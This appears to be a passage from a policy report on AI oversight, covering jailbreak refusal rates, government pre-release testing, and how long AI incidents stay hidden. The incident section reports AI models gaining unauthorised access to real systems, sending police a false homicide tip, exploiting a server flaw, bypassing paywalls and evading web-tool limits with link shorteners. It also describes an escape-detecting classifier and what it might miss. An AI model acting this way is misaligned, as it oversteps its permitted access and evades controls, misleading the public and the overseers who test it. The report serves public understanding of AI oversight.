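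OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards. In its cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into helping with forbidden tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. The improvement is smaller against a persistent attacker. If ten different tricks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work 59% of the time. OpenAI also refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky, and repeated attempts would give its monitoring more chances to detect them. For the same release, OpenAI published new tests of how well the model stays within its authorised limits.

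Outsiders also tested the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release. The AI Security Institute, a government body, examined an early version in four days of tests that ended on 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched the model. On 1 December, the institute published its findings, which it said supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating.

This meets half of the definition of strong oversight. Independent inspectors could examine the system, but OpenAI set the threshold, chose the safeguards and decided to release it. In the United States, the rules on such decisions are mostly not binding. GO-Science describes American policy as having moved from putting safety first to a "growth-first", less regulated approach, and the accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. President Trump has since assigned a new government unit, the Super Intelligence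 Force, to supervise AI development and safety, but it is too new to have a record.

Inspectors also struggle to keep up, as assumed in the illustrative scores. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the first Astra models that the institute tried on it succeeded. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model, and by May its tasks were too short for the strongest ones. Inspectors cannot use a test that every new model passes to tell which model is more dangerous. Faster progress therefore makes tests obsolete sooner, even where developers cooperate fully.

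### How long incidents stay hidden

Another measure of oversight is the time between a failure and its discovery. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The incidents arose from the checks for dangerous abilities that the models were undergoing before release.

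A smaller case has clearer dates. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, reports that a police website for unsolved murders received the false tip on 18 July. The White House says that Anthropic discovered a set of incidents in late September, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the company notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Most of that delay came before Anthropic discovered the incidents.

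The tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which belongs to Anthropic's smallest line of models. Rules that cover only the most capable systems could miss such a case. The developer also had to find the problem, because the police couldn't know that an AI had written the message.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this incident with three other kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassing a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effects and were much less severe than those it reported in July and September. It informed the agencies involved and the White House, and restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

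Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For the behaviour it covers, this shortens the detection delay from weeks to moments. But a model that is allowed to browse the web and submits a false form isn't escaping its environment, so it's unclear whether this classifier would have caught the Philadelphia tip.

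A rise in reported incidents could mean that models are misbehaving more often, that developers are looking harder, or that new supervisors are making companies more willing to admit what they find. Anthropic says it is trying to publish such reports more often, so its count could rise even if its models behaved better.

### Four goals at two tiers

Putting the pairs together gives a different combination for each tier.

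| | Frontier models | Widely available models |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Rapid | Rapid, some months later |
| Oversight | Partial: outside tests, but developers decide | Weak: defenders can protect themselves, but nobody can stop the use |
| Control | Concentrated | Decentralised |
| AI services | Cheaper with each model for the same task | Cheap |

Neither tier meets all four goals. The frontier lacks decentralised control and has only part of the oversight, while the widely available tier lacks oversight. These resemble two of the three-goal combinations that were nearly stable in the illustrative cross-impact matrix. In that matrix, the frontier's combination fails because oversight breaks down, and the other fails because control becomes concentrated. The difficulties testers have had at the frontier are consistent with the first failure. There is little sign so far of the second, since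 open models have been spreading.

The matrix allowed only one state of control for the whole world, but in practice the tiers exist side by side. Splitting both control and oversight into one category for frontier models and another for all other models would raise the number of combinations from 16 to 64. One of the 64 is the tiered arrangement discussed earlier, with strong oversight at the frontier and free use of weaker models, which the original 16 couldn't represent.

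### One history and no control group

The NCSC's account shows that attackers now use cheap open-weight models, but we cannot observe how many attacks there would have been from 2023 to 2026 without them. Some attackers use resold access to closed models, and others might have switched to it.

A common cause can also make two goals look incompatible. American policy turned towards growth in 2025, which could have led to both weaker oversight and faster progress. A government with other priorities might have had strong oversight and nearly the same pace of progress. The record can't show how much slower progress would have been under such a government, because independent inspectors could never routinely stop the release of a leading model during these years.

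The fact that something hasn't happened in such a short period is the weakest evidence of all. As of March 2026, no model was recorded completing the institute's simulated attack on a small company network. By December, two models had broken into a much better defended network. Strong oversight of widely available models has no precedent either, but the chip verification and remote inspection that might make it possible are still mostly proposals, so their absence from the record doesn't show that they would fail.
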